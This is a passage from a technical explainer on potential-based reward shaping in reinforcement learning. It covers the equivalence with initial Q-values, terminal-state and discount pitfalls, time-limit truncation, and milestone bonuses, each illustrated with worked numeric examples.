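L and L′ already prefer the correct direction by the same margin, while the plain agent has no preference. A bad potential also affects L and L′ equally. With the backward potential from the earlier example, the entries of L′ for right and left become 43 and 70, so it prefers left, the wrong direction, by 27 points, as L does. The cause is easy to see in L′, whose starting table gives square 1 a value of 90 and square 4, next to the goal, a value of 0.

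The equivalence also doesn't cover every starting table. A potential on states raises all the actions in a state by the same amount, so it can't start one action higher than another. If L starts from zeros, neither L nor L′ has a preference among actions on its first visit to a state. A designer could advise the agent to move right by starting every entry for moving right at 1 and every entry for moving left at 0, but no potential on states can reproduce that advice. Wiewiora and colleagues address advice about actions in a separate 2003 paper.

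Some rewards have the same effect as changing the agent's starting values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 per step corresponds to a potential of 10 everywhere. In a task that never ends, an agent that receives this penalty and starts with zeros behaves exactly like an agent that receives no penalty and starts with 10 in every entry. The penalty makes untried actions look better by comparison, because the agent has been penalized for every action it has tried.

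### The conditions

The proof needs a table with a separate entry for each state and action, so that each update changes only one entry. It also needs the same experiences, learning rate and discount factor for both agents, and a fixed potential that depends only on the state. If the potential also depended on the action, we couldn't take it out of the maximum, and the starting tables would favour some actions over others.

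The first update above shows what happens when some of these conditions fail. With all of them in place, both errors were 1.6:

| Change to the example | L's error | L′'s error |
|---|---|---|
| Φ(s′) rises from 4 to 6 after training begins but before the move | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| The designer leaves out the discount and pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 2 | 1.6 |
| The episode ends at s′, which keeps its potential of 4 | 1.6 | −2 |

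Devlin and Kudenko repeat the induction for a changing potential and find that it fails when the agents reach a state whose potential has changed, because L′ still has the old potential in its table. The agents may then prefer different actions for a while. Devlin and Kudenko also prove that the optimal policy can stay the same under a changing potential, even though the equivalence fails.

Wiewiora doesn't discuss the end of an episode. Grześ explains that learning algorithms set the value of a terminal state to zero because no action or reward follows it. If s′ is terminal, L′ therefore uses zero as its value instead of 4. If the potential of s′ is also zero, L's shaping reward is −2 and the errors match again.

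The conditions for the equivalence are not very strict for a tabular agent with an ε-greedy policy, because the standard setup meets all of them except at the end of an episode. But they exclude many other learners, including the one in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, which calls the conditions "unrealistically strict".

### What the note proves and what it only states

Wiewiora writes, "We prove this result only for the Q-learning algorithm", then states without giving the proofs that the results extend to Sarsa, other temporal-difference methods, and versions of these algorithms with eligibility traces. Temporal-difference methods, including Q-learning, correct an estimate using the reward just received and a later estimate.

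The extension to Sarsa is easy to check. Where Q-learning uses the highest entry for the next state, Sarsa uses the entry for the action a′ that the agent actually takes there. Its error with shaping is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Without shaping, but with Φ added to both entries, the error is

r + γ[ Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ]

These are the same, and there is no maximum. The agents must take the same next action, so a′ becomes part of the experience they share. A variant, expected Sarsa, averages over the possible next actions using the policy's probabilities. The policy must then be advantage-based even for Theorem 1, because otherwise the two agents would compute different averages.

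The equivalence also holds with eligibility traces. A trace is a fading record of how recently the agent took each action in each state. The agent corrects all the recent entries in proportion to their traces, instead of correcting only the latest one. The traces depend on the agent's past states and actions, not on the size of its Q-values, so equal errors still lead to equal changes. Some versions of Q-learning erase the traces when the agent takes an action other than the one with the highest entry. L and L′ have the same highest-valued action in each state, so they erase their traces at the same time.

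"Other temporal-difference methods" can't mean all of them, because the proof covers rules that compare Q-values with one another but not rules that compare them with a fixed number. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* uses Q-UCB, a version of Q-learning that gives the agent a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. The bonus alone wouldn't break the equivalence, because it depends on the number of tries, which is the same for both agents. But Q-UCB also limits the value of any state to a fixed maximum, H. Suppose H is 5, the best entry for the next state is 3 in L's table, and the potential of that state is 4. The best entry in L′'s table is then 7, which Q-UCB cuts to 5. Since Q-UCB has no discounting, L′'s error is then 2 lower than L's.

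### Why not just fill in the table?

Wiewiora concludes that in tasks with discrete states, a designer should initialise the Q-values with the potential and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. The agent would behave as it would with shaping, but there would be no shaping reward to compute at each step, so the designer couldn't forget its discount or mishandle the last step of an episode. The table is also easier to read, since its entries estimate returns in the original task, without a potential subtracted from them. If there are too many states to fill in beforehand, the program can write in the potential the first time it looks up a state.

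In these terms, Φ(s) is a first guess at the value of a state. If Φ = V\*, then L′ starts with 79.1 in both entries for square 2 of the corridor. That value is correct for moving right and 16.93 too high for moving left, so the agent only has to learn how much each wrong move reduces the return.

When states are continuous, such as the angle of a bicycle, there are infinitely many of them, so a table cannot list them all. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still be useful in this case, because any function of the state can serve as a potential, even if the agent has only a coarse description of the state. Wiewiora leaves the analysis of this case to future research.

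The two methods can give different results when several positions share the same Q-values. Suppose an agent moves along a track 1 metre long but stores only one set of Q-values for every 10 centimetres. Let the potential be ten times the position in metres. With γ = 0.9, a step from 0.31 to 0.38 metres earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3.8 − 3.1 = 0.32, and the step back earns −1.01. Both positions lie in the same 10-centimetre section, so the agent can learn from these rewards that moving forward is better there. The table can hold only one starting value per section, say 3.5. An agent that starts from this value and receives no shaping rewards computes an error of 0.9 × 3.5 − 3.5 = −0.35 for either step, so it learns nothing about which direction is better.

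A further difficulty is that neural networks compute Q-values from shared weights, so one update can change the values of many states at once. Müller and Kudenko describe setting the initial Q-values as challenging in deep reinforcement learning, which uses such networks. They add that a state's Q-value may have changed from its initial value before the agent first visits that state. When they sampled untrained networks for Cart Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the initial Q-values usually fell between −1 and 1, depending on the random starting weights.

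A designer can avoid this by keeping the potential out of the weights. Let f(s, a) be the output of the network, and let the agent use

Q′(s, a) = f(s, a) + Φ(s)

where training changes f but never Φ. The calculation in Theorem 1 then works with f in place of Q₀ + ΔQ, so the errors are the same as for a network that receives shaping rewards and uses f alone. Φ doesn't depend on the weights, so equal errors also produce equal changes to the weights under the usual Q-learning update. The same device works for the agent on the track, if Φ uses its exact position. So the equivalence can survive without a table, but only if the starting guess remains a separate, fixed term. If the designer instead trains the network to imitate Φ before learning begins, later updates can erase parts of the guess before the agent has used them.

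### The paragraph on goals

The note's third section, "Shaping in Goal-Directed Tasks", is a single paragraph and contains no theorem. It concerns tasks in which an agent must reach a goal region as quickly as possible. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that initial Q-values strongly affect how long an agent takes to find a goal, and concludes that a designer must choose the potential carefully because it has the same effect as the choice of initial Q-values.

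The goal region in that paragraph is a fixed part of the task. The agent doesn't receive a goal as an input or learn one policy for many goals, so the note proves nothing specific to goal-conditioned agents. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states the theorem for those agents, labels it "Wiewiora, 2003, adapted for goal-conditioning", and proves it for updates that average over the possible next states.

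## When do terminal states and discounting break the guarantee?

The telescoping proof of the 1999 theorem assumes that the agent keeps acting forever, so the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. In practice, most training uses episodes that end, after which the program resets the agent to the start. Grześ analyzed how ending an episode affects the guarantee.

### What a finished episode leaves over

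Suppose an episode ends in state s_N after N steps. The potentials of the states in between cancel as before, and the two ends remain:

shaped return = task return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Subtracting Φ(s₀) can't change which policy is optimal, because every policy loses the same amount. But the agent's actions affect where and when the episode ends, so γᴺΦ(s_N) can differ between policies. In effect, the agent gets an extra reward for finishing in a state with high potential.

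In Grześ's example, an agent in a state with potential 0 can step into either of two terminal states:

| Terminal state | Task reward | Potential | Reward with shaping | The same at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 1000 | 1000γ | 900 |
| g₂ | 100 | 10 | 100 + 10γ | 109 |

Without shaping, the agent should choose g₂. With shaping, it does better in g₁ whenever 1000γ > 100 + 10γ, or γ > 10/99 (about 0.101). Practical discount factors are usually far above that. A very small γ wouldn't restore the guarantee, because for any fixed γ above zero, some other potentials would reverse the preference.

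A single terminal state can also break the guarantee if γ is below 1. Adding a constant to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential, and Müller and Kudenko point out that this can change the optimal policy if episodes end. Suppose we add 20 to every reward in the corridor, which corresponds to a potential of −200 in every square and in G. From square 4, finishing is now worth 120, but moving back and forth between squares 4 and 3 forever is worth 19/(1 − 0.9) = 190. The agent does better by never finishing, because it stops receiving the extra 20 per step once the episode ends.

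If we give G a potential of 0 instead, the shaping reward for the last step rises from 20 to 200, and finishing is worth 300. That is 110 more than moving back and forth, the same margin as in the original task.

### Where the missing payment went

None of this contradicts the theorem. In an infinite-horizon model, the agent never leaves a terminal state, and the task reward there is always zero. If g₁ has a potential of 1000 and γ is 0.9, the shaping reward for staying there is 0.9 × 1000 − 1000 = −100 per step. The discounted total, counted from the first step in g₁, is −1000, which exactly cancels what the agent gained by arriving. If a training program resets the agent on arrival, the agent never receives these negative rewards.

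Without discounting, staying in g₁ earns no shaping reward, positive or negative, so even an endless stay would not cancel the gain. For undiscounted tasks, Ng, Harada and Russell required shaping rewards to be zero in goal states. Grześ objects that this requirement covers steps out of a goal, which an agent never takes, and that the goal's potential can still affect the reward for the step into it.

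Grześ had already published an example of the problem in a 2010 thesis. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits the observation to Eck, Soh, Devlin and Kudenko, who in 2016 restricted the guarantee to infinite horizons. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* also describes the terminal-state condition as a later addition to the 1999 theorem.

### Zero potential at the end

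Grześ proposes setting Φ(s_N) = 0 wherever a trajectory ends. The leftover term is then zero, and every policy's return from s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀), as in the infinite case. The shaping reward on the last step offsets whatever the agent gained or lost from earlier changes in potential. In the two-exit example, the agent now receives 0 for entering g₁ and 100 for entering g₂.

The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* reach the same result for a task with a fixed number of steps by working backwards from the last step. They leave the final state's potential as it is but subtract it in a final reward, which gives the same total.

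It might seem simpler to pay no shaping reward on the last step, and Grześ's thesis proposed exactly that. The later paper explains why it fails. Dropping the last shaping reward stops the telescoping sum one step early, which leaves

γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}) − Φ(s₀)

With no shaping reward on the last step, the potential of the second-to-last state can change the policy. Suppose the agent must pass through an anteroom before each exit, and the anteroom has a potential of 1000 on the route to g₁ and 10 on the route to g₂. The route to g₁ is then worth 1000γ and the route to g₂ is worth 10γ + 100γ = 110γ, so the agent prefers g₁ at every γ above zero. If the last step is shaped and the exits have zero potential, that step subtracts the anteroom's potential. The routes are then worth 0 and 100γ, as they are without shaping.

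Without discounting, the terminal potentials can be nonzero as long as they are all equal. Grześ shows this by writing the task as a linear program, an optimisation problem whose variables count how often the agent takes each action in each state. All the shaping terms cancel except the terminal potentials, each weighted by the probability of ending in that state. These probabilities add up to 1, so a potential of C at every terminal state adds C to the return of every policy. With discounting, it adds γᴺC, which depends on the number of steps N the agent takes to reach a terminal state. This is why a constant potential of −200 could change the optimal policy in the corridor.

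A designer who writes the potential by hand can set it to zero at terminal states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns that a potential learned from data is not guaranteed to be zero there, so the designer has to impose it. *Event2Reward* (2026), which uses a model's predictions of a robot's progress as the potential, sets it to zero at absorbing terminal states.

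### What the zero does to the last step

The rule keeps the optimal policy, but the shaped reward on the last step can mislead an agent that has only begun to learn. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid divided by a strip of lava with one gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. One of their potentials was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start.

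Halfway to the goal, the potential is −0.5. Stepping into lava raises it to 0 and earns a shaping reward of +0.5, while the best step toward the goal earns only about +0.12. But over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or succeeds. An agent that dies just gets the rest of that total immediately, so lava is never the better choice overall.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that this would cause more deaths early in training, and it did. During the first 500,000 steps, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. A potential based on the shortest safe path raised the figure only to 28.9%. The bonus for dying is similar in size under both potentials, so it can't fully explain the increase under the straight-line potential. A straight line to the goal often runs through the lava, which probably accounts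 for some of the difference.

A positive potential has the opposite effect, because the last step subtracts the agent's accumulated potential, even when that step reaches the goal. The step looks attractive only if the task's reward for reaching the goal outweighs that loss.

Some researchers choose not to set terminal potentials to zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task with a reward only at the goal. With zero terminal potentials, every episode that misses the goal has the same shaped return, however close the agent came. The method therefore keeps non-zero potentials in terminal states, giving up the guarantee of an identical optimal policy in the hope of faster learning.

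### The same condition for initial Q-values

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values needs the same condition, as an earlier example showed. Both learners value a terminal state at zero, so on a step into one, the errors of the shaped learner L and the initialised learner L′ are

δQ(s, a) = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − Q(s, a)

δQ′(s, a) = r − Q′(s, a)

Since Q′(s, a) is Φ(s) higher than Q(s, a), the errors differ by γΦ(s′). They match only if the terminal potential is zero.

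In the two-exit example, the starting state has a potential of 0, so L and L′ begin with the same entries. Let each agent try both actions once with a learning rate of 0.5:

| Learner | Entry for g₁ | Entry for g₂ | Preferred exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, with shaping rewards | 450 | 54.5 | g₁ |
| L′, with initial values | 0 | 50 | g₂ |

With more training, L's entries approach 900 and 109, while those of L′ approach 0 and 100. L′ finds the better exit because it learns from the task reward alone.

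L′ is safe only if the program uses zero for terminal states. If a designer filled the whole table with potentials, including the rows for g₁ and g₂, and the update rule read those rows, L′ would also learn 900 and 109. No update would correct the terminal rows, because the agent never acts in a terminal state. The two learners would agree again, and both would choose the wrong exit.

### Episodes that run out of time

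Many training programs also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Whether the last state should then have a potential of zero depends on why the episode stops.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software library for training environments, distinguishes termination from truncation. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a state that ends the task. It is truncated when the program cuts it off although the task could have continued. The paper's example is a car race over a set number of laps. If the race terminates at the finish line, a driver loses nothing by crossing it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later. If the program only stops recording there, the driver should drive as though the race will continue.

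The learner's update uses a value of zero after termination, but after truncation it should still include an estimate of what would have followed, which is known as bootstrapping. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows what happens when a program confuses the two. The experiment used a grid without shaping, with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, and stopped each episode after three steps.

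An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to head for the goal worth 50, which is right if the limit exists only for training. An agent that could see how much time was left went to the nearer goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put to avoid the penalty for moving, which is right if the limit is part of the task. A standard agent, which treated time-outs as terminations but couldn't see the time left, learned a policy that was wrong in both cases, because it always set off for the nearer goal, even when it had no chance of arriving.

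Shaping adds a second decision at the time limit. Return to the corridor with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and γ = 0.9, and let time run out just as the agent steps from square 3 to square 4. Suppose the agent has already learned that the shaped value of square 4 is 91. These are the four possible new estimates for the step:

| At the cut-off, the program | Square 4 keeps its potential of 9 | Square 4 gets a potential of 0 |
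|---|---|---|
| adds the discounted value of square 4 | 83 | 74.9 |
| adds nothing for what would follow | 1.1 | −7 |

If the task really continues, the correct value is 83, as in the corridor's shaped table. If it really ends, the correct value is −7, the sum of −1 for the step and −6 for the potential of square 3. The other two combinations are wrong for both tasks. The value 74.9 leaves out a potential that the agent's estimate of the future assumes it still has. The value 1.1 includes a reward for being in a high-potential square when time runs out.

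This explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Grześ requires a potential of zero even when a trajectory stops after a fixed number of steps, and Müller and Kudenko say the same of truncated episodes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero in the lava and at the goal but keep the ordinary potential at the time limit. Zero is correct in Grześ's identity because it sums rewards only until the episode stops. A learner that bootstraps past the time limit needs the ordinary potential, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar list correct bootstrapping at the time limit among the conditions for an exact equivalence in their type of agent.

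Pardo and colleagues argue that when the time limit is part of the task, the remaining time is part of the state. Square 4 with ten steps left is then a different state from square 4 with none left, so the first can have a potential of 9 and the second a potential of 0. Grześ similarly allows a state to have a potential of zero when a trajectory ends there and its usual potential when a trajectory passes through it.

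A mistake at the time limit may do little harm if episodes are long relative to the discount horizon. In the lava experiments, the limit was 324 steps and γ was 0.99, so the leftover was at most about 4% of the largest potential. With γ = 0.999 and the same limit, it could be as much as 72%.

### Leaving out the discount

It is easy to forget the γ in the shaping reward, because the natural measure of progress is the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). We can split that difference into two parts:

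Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracket is ordinary potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the policy. The rest is an extra payment of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) each time the agent enters a state or stays in it. Over a trajectory, these payments add up to

(1 − γ) [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The agent is therefore rewarded for spending time in states with high potentials. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10, it receives 1 point for every step it stays in such a state. If it stays forever, the discounted total is 10, which equals the state's potential. In an undiscounted task, 1 − γ is zero, so the plain difference is correct.

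Suppose a robot is about to push a plug into a socket. The task reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The robot's current state has a potential of 0.8, and an attempt succeeds half the time. Success and failure both end the episode, with a terminal potential of zero. The robot can also hold the plug still indefinitely.

| Choice | Task reward | With γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), γ = 0.9 | With Φ(s′) − Φ(s) |
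|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Hold still for ever | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

With the discount, the robot is penalized 0.08 per step for holding still, and attempting is better by 0.5, as in the original task. Holding still carries no penalty if the discount is left out, so the robot does better by never trying. An attempt would be worthwhile only if its success rate were above 80%.

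Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, derive this incentive for robots whose reward comes from a learned estimate of progress. They found that an agent trained without their policy-invariant shaping reached "good-enough" states and stayed there. On three real-world tasks, success averaged 85.0% with the full method and 41.3% without the shaping. The simpler reward they describe lacks both the discount γ and a separate reward for completing the task, so the missing γ may not explain the whole drop.

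With negative potentials, the extra reward becomes a penalty. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the agent receives a small penalty on every step, which grows with that distance. This pushes it toward the goal, but also toward any other way of ending the episode. If the goal is distant and its reward small, falling into a nearby trap may be the better choice.

The guarantee depends on the shaping reward using the same discount factor as the learner. If the shaping reward uses g and the learner uses γ, each step adds a leftover reward of (g − γ)Φ(s′). Suppose the learner uses γ = 0.99 but the designer copies g = 0.9 from an earlier project. An agent that stays for ever in a state with a potential of 10 then accumulates a discounted leftover of −90. Leaving out the shaping discount (g = 1) would have produced a leftover of only +10.

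Training logs often show undiscounted totals, which can also mislead researchers. In three of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's runs on a similar grid without lava, the agent never learned the task. The episodes in which it ran out of time collected 2.51 to 2.77 points, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for those in which it reached the goal. Because their potential was negative, correct shaping added a small reward on every step, and the episodes that timed out had the most steps. Discounting removes nearly all of this advantage, but ranking episodes by their raw totals would have put the failures first.

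Some recent rewards also omit the discount, though nobody claims a guarantee for them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses rewards written by a language model and states that they don't enforce the discount correction, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover them. The shaping term of a 2026 web agent, discussed later, also leaves out γ.

### Several agents

When several agents learn together, the counterpart of an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping lowers all of one agent's returns from a given start by the same amount, so its best response stays the same. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011)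 proved that potential-based shaping is also necessary for this guarantee, and allowed each agent its own potential. But Devlin and Kudenko's proof assumes that play never ends. Grześ shows that in a two-step coordination game, a large potential on a terminal state where both agents lose 10 points creates a new equilibrium there. Even when shaping preserves the equilibria, it can affect which one the agents reach. In Devlin and Kudenko's version of the game, agents settled on the best equilibrium in 72% of runs without shaping, 100% with a helpful potential and 0% with a misleading one.

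## Does adding milestone rewards preserve the optimal policy?

Adding milestone rewards does not always preserve the optimal policy. A milestone reward can make an agent keep returning to the milestone or take a detour to reach it. The bonus preserves the optimal policy if the designer writes it as a change in potential, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the state records which milestones the agent has reached. A plain bonus can also leave the optimal policy unchanged, depending on the task.

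### Bonuses the agent can collect again

A milestone that pays on every visit can cause loops, like the extra reward for moving right in the corridor.

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the goal has a reward of 10, a milestone has a reward of 100 on every visit, and γ = 0.9. The agent can re-enter the milestone directly from itself, and doing so forever is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1000, so the agent never moves on to the goal. If the goal is one step away, any milestone reward above 1 is enough to keep the agent from moving on.

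They also trained Q-learning agents on a small Pacman game, in which the agent wins by eating all the food before a ghost catches it. A win earned 10 points and a loss cost 10. These are the win rates with different extra rewards:

| Extra reward | After 500 episodes | After 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| 1 per food pellet | 33.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 per food pellet | 57.8% | 97.9% |
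| 1 per food pellet and 1 per step survived | 1.9% | 12.9% |

An agent can eat each pellet only once, but it can collect the survival reward for as long as it stays alive. Agents trained with that reward concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and the ghost eventually caught them. Their low win rate shows how much a repeatable reward can distract a learner, but it doesn't prove that the optimal policy had changed, because the agents were still improving when training stopped.

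### One-off bonuses

Giving each bonus only once per episode stops the loops, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that a one-time bonus can still change which trajectory the agent prefers.

Suppose an agent starts in S and has to reach G, which gives a reward of 10. It can go through X (S → X → G), or it can visit a milestone M first (S → M → X → G). With γ = 0.9, the two-step route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the three-step route is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the agent also gets a one-off bonus b for reaching M, it receives that bonus on the first step, so the longer route is worth 8.1 + b. Any bonus above 0.9 makes the longer route the better choice.

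That is less than a tenth of the reward at the goal, and the threshold falls as γ rises. In general, the threshold is 10γ(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 a bonus of 0.1 is enough. Without discounting or step costs, the two routes are equally good, so any bonus favours the detour.

The designer can use the same milestone safely by turning it into a potential. Let the potential be 0 until the agent reaches M and b from then on, and let it drop to 0 when the episode ends, as Grześ requires. The longer route then earns these shaping rewards:

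| Step | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Shaping reward | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to M | 0.9b − 0 | 0.9b | 0.9b |
| M to X | 0.9b − b | −0.1b | −0.09b |
| X to G | 0 − b | −b | −0.81b |

The last column adds up to zero. On the short route the potential is always 0, so there is no shaping reward. The routes are still worth 9 and 8.1, whatever the size of b.

The agent still gets an immediate reward for reaching M, but later penalties cancel it. The agent loses a little on each later step and the rest at the end. Even an agent that reaches M and then wanders forever loses the full reward, because it loses 0.1b on every step, which adds up to 0.9b after discounting and exactly equals the original reward.

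### Milestones that every success must pass

Zhai and colleagues prove that, under fairly strict conditions, a designer can rule out detours by rewarding only milestones that lie on every route to the goal. Actions must be deterministic, each milestone must be a single state that the agent can enter at most once, and every route must pass all the milestones in the same order. If each milestone carries the same bonus, the agent produced by value iteration still takes the shortest path. Value iteration computes values by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly to every state. The shortest path reaches each milestone as early as possible, so it is the best path for every bonus as well as for the goal.

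As in the example with M, the guarantee no longer holds if different routes pass different milestones. Zhai and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the bonuses generally let value iteration find a route to the goal in fewer rounds, but that route may not be the shortest.

It also matters that each milestone is a single state. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte et al., 2020) describes a robot that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. One method in the paper trains the robot to reach each subgoal as quickly as possible, so it goes to the nearest coffee station even though another station lies on a shorter route to the office.

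A one-off bonus for getting coffee can cause the same mistake. Suppose the robot can get coffee on step 2 and reach the office on step 8, or get it on step 4 and reach the office on step 6. If the delivery gives a reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, the second route's discounted return is about 1.12 higher without the bonus. But the first route collects the bonus two steps earlier, so a bonus above about 6.6 makes it the better route.

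If outcomes depend on chance, a compulsory milestone can mislead even without discounting. Suppose a robot has to lift a vase and put it on a shelf, which is worth 1. Policy A uses a gentle grip. It lifts the vase in 60% of episodes and then always gets it to the shelf. Policy B uses a hard grip. It always lifts the vase but breaks half of them on the way. Now add a bonus b for lifting the vase:

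| Policy | Lifts the vase | Succeeds | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0.6 + 0.6b |
| B | 100% | 50% | 0.5 + b |

Policy A is better at the task, but any milestone bonus above 0.25 gives policy B a higher total reward because B reaches the milestone more often.

With a bonus of 0.5, a success earns 1.5 and a failure earns at most 0.5, but B still has the higher average return, 1.0 against 0.9. So the optimal policy can change even if every success scores higher than every failure. *Tev* (2026), a method for rewarding progress on long tasks, also keeps successes above failures, but deliberately gives up policy invariance to reward partial progress. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also places its milestone rewards outside the classical potential-based setting.

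Potential-based shaping cannot give lasting credit for partial progress. If the robot's potential is b while it holds the vase and 0 at the end of the episode, it gains b by lifting the vase and loses b at the end, whether the vase is on the shelf or in pieces. The returns of A and B are therefore 0.6 and 0.5 again.

### When a plain bonus does no harm

Let V(π) be the return of policy π from the task reward, and let n(π) be the expected number of bonuses it collects, with later ones discounted. Adding a bonus of b each time changes the policy's return to

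V(π) + b · n(π)

If n(π) is the same for every policy, the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return and can't affect which policy is best. This condition is also necessary if the bonus must preserve the set of optimal policies for every task reward. Suppose the task reward is zero everywhere, so that all policies are optimal. If some policies collect more bonuses than others, only those that collect the most remain optimal after the bonus is added.

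An undiscounted task meets this condition if every policy eventually finishes and every route passes every milestone once, because each policy then collects all the bonuses. If the bonuses' discounted total is the same on every trajectory from a state, not just on average, the bonuses must be potential-based, as in the proof of the 1999 converse.

A bonus can also be harmless because it is small. The best policy π\* stays ahead of another policy π as long as

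b · [n(π) − n(π\*)] < V(π\*) − V(π)

In the two-route example, the gap in value is 0.9 and the detour collects one more bonus, so the threshold is 0.9/1 = 0.9. In the vase example, the gap is 0.1 and policy B collects 0.4 more bonuses per episode, so the threshold is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

A designer who doesn't know how often each policy collects the bonus can use a cruder rule. If no bonus is negative, it is enough that the largest discounted total any policy can collect is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. For the vase, this rule limits the bonus to less than 0.1, which is stricter than necessary. ("Next best" here refers to policies that always take the same action in a given state, since a policy that occasionally acts at random can come as close to the best one as we like.)

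The rule requires the designer to know the gap, which is hard to estimate before anyone has solved the task. The gap may also be very small, as between two routes of nearly equal length. If two routes are equally good but only one passes the milestone, even a tiny bonus breaks the tie. The agent still learns a policy that is optimal for the original task, but the other optimal policy is no longer optimal with the bonus, so strict policy invariance fails. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes a correction that avoids this by keeping the optimal actions tied and all others strictly worse.

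A small bonus can also change the order of the policies below the best one. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards rank all policies identically only if they differ by potential-based shaping, redistribution over next states, positive scaling or some combination of these. A milestone bonus that changes the reward in any other way must reorder some policies. In the two-route task, a bonus of 0.5 leaves the short route best, but an agent that reaches M and then wanders forever now earns 0.5, while one that skips M and takes 30 steps to reach G earns about 0.47. If training stops before the agent finds the best policy, the agent may end up with the policy that never reaches G.

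### Why the state needs a record

A one-off bonus depends on the past, because the agent gets it only the first time it enters M. If the state is just the agent's position, the task with the bonus is no longer a Markov decision process, and the 1999 theorem doesn't apply to it. Adding a record of the milestones reached to the state makes the task a Markov decision process again, so the theorem applies.

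Adding a record of the milestones reached makes the state space larger. With four milestones, the record has five possible values (zero to four reached) if the order is fixed, and 2⁴ = 16 if they can be reached in any order. Sometimes the state already contains the record. In Pacman, for example, the state includes the positions of the remaining food, which identifies the pellets the agent has eaten.

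The record has to be available to the agent as well as to the reward function. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the reward function uses a memory that lasts for one episode to give a bonus only once. The agent's input is a 7 × 7 view of the grid, which doesn't include that memory.

The two-route task shows what can go wrong, even with a potential-based reward. Let the potential after reaching M be 2. The step from X to G then earns 10 if the agent came directly and 10 − 2 = 8 if it came through M. Suppose the agent's table has only one row for X, and the agent arrives equally often by each route. A Q-learning agent with a small learning rate will then estimate the last step at about 9. Working backwards, it gets these values for its first move:

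| First move from S | One row for X | Separate rows for X with and without the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| To X | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| To M | 1.8 + 0.9 × (−0.2 + 0.9 × 9) = 8.91 | 1.8 + 0.9 × (−0.2 + 0.9 × 8) = 8.1 |

With one row, the agent prefers the detour. After the detour, it should expect only 8 for the last step, but its table has 9, so it underestimates how much it loses by giving back the potential. Changing how often it takes each route doesn't help. Even if it nearly always goes directly, so that its estimate for the last step is close to 10, it values the detour at 9.72 and the direct route at 9. With separate rows, the values are correct.

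Complete episodes still return 9 and 8.1 in both cases, so an agent that compared whole episodes would choose correctly. Q-learning makes the mistake because it uses the value of X in place of the rewards that follow.

### Potentials that count milestones

Ng, Harada and Russell included a task with milestones in their 1999 paper. An agent crosses a grid and has to visit four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Every step costs 1 and there is no discounting. They enlarged the state to include the flags collected so far and, as Klassen presents it, used the potential

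Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) · t

Here n is the number of flags the agent has collected, and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal. The four flags and the goal divide the journey into five legs, of which 5 − n remain. Subtracting 0.5 assumes that the agent is halfway through its current leg. The formula therefore roughly estimates the optimal value, which is minus the expected number of remaining steps.

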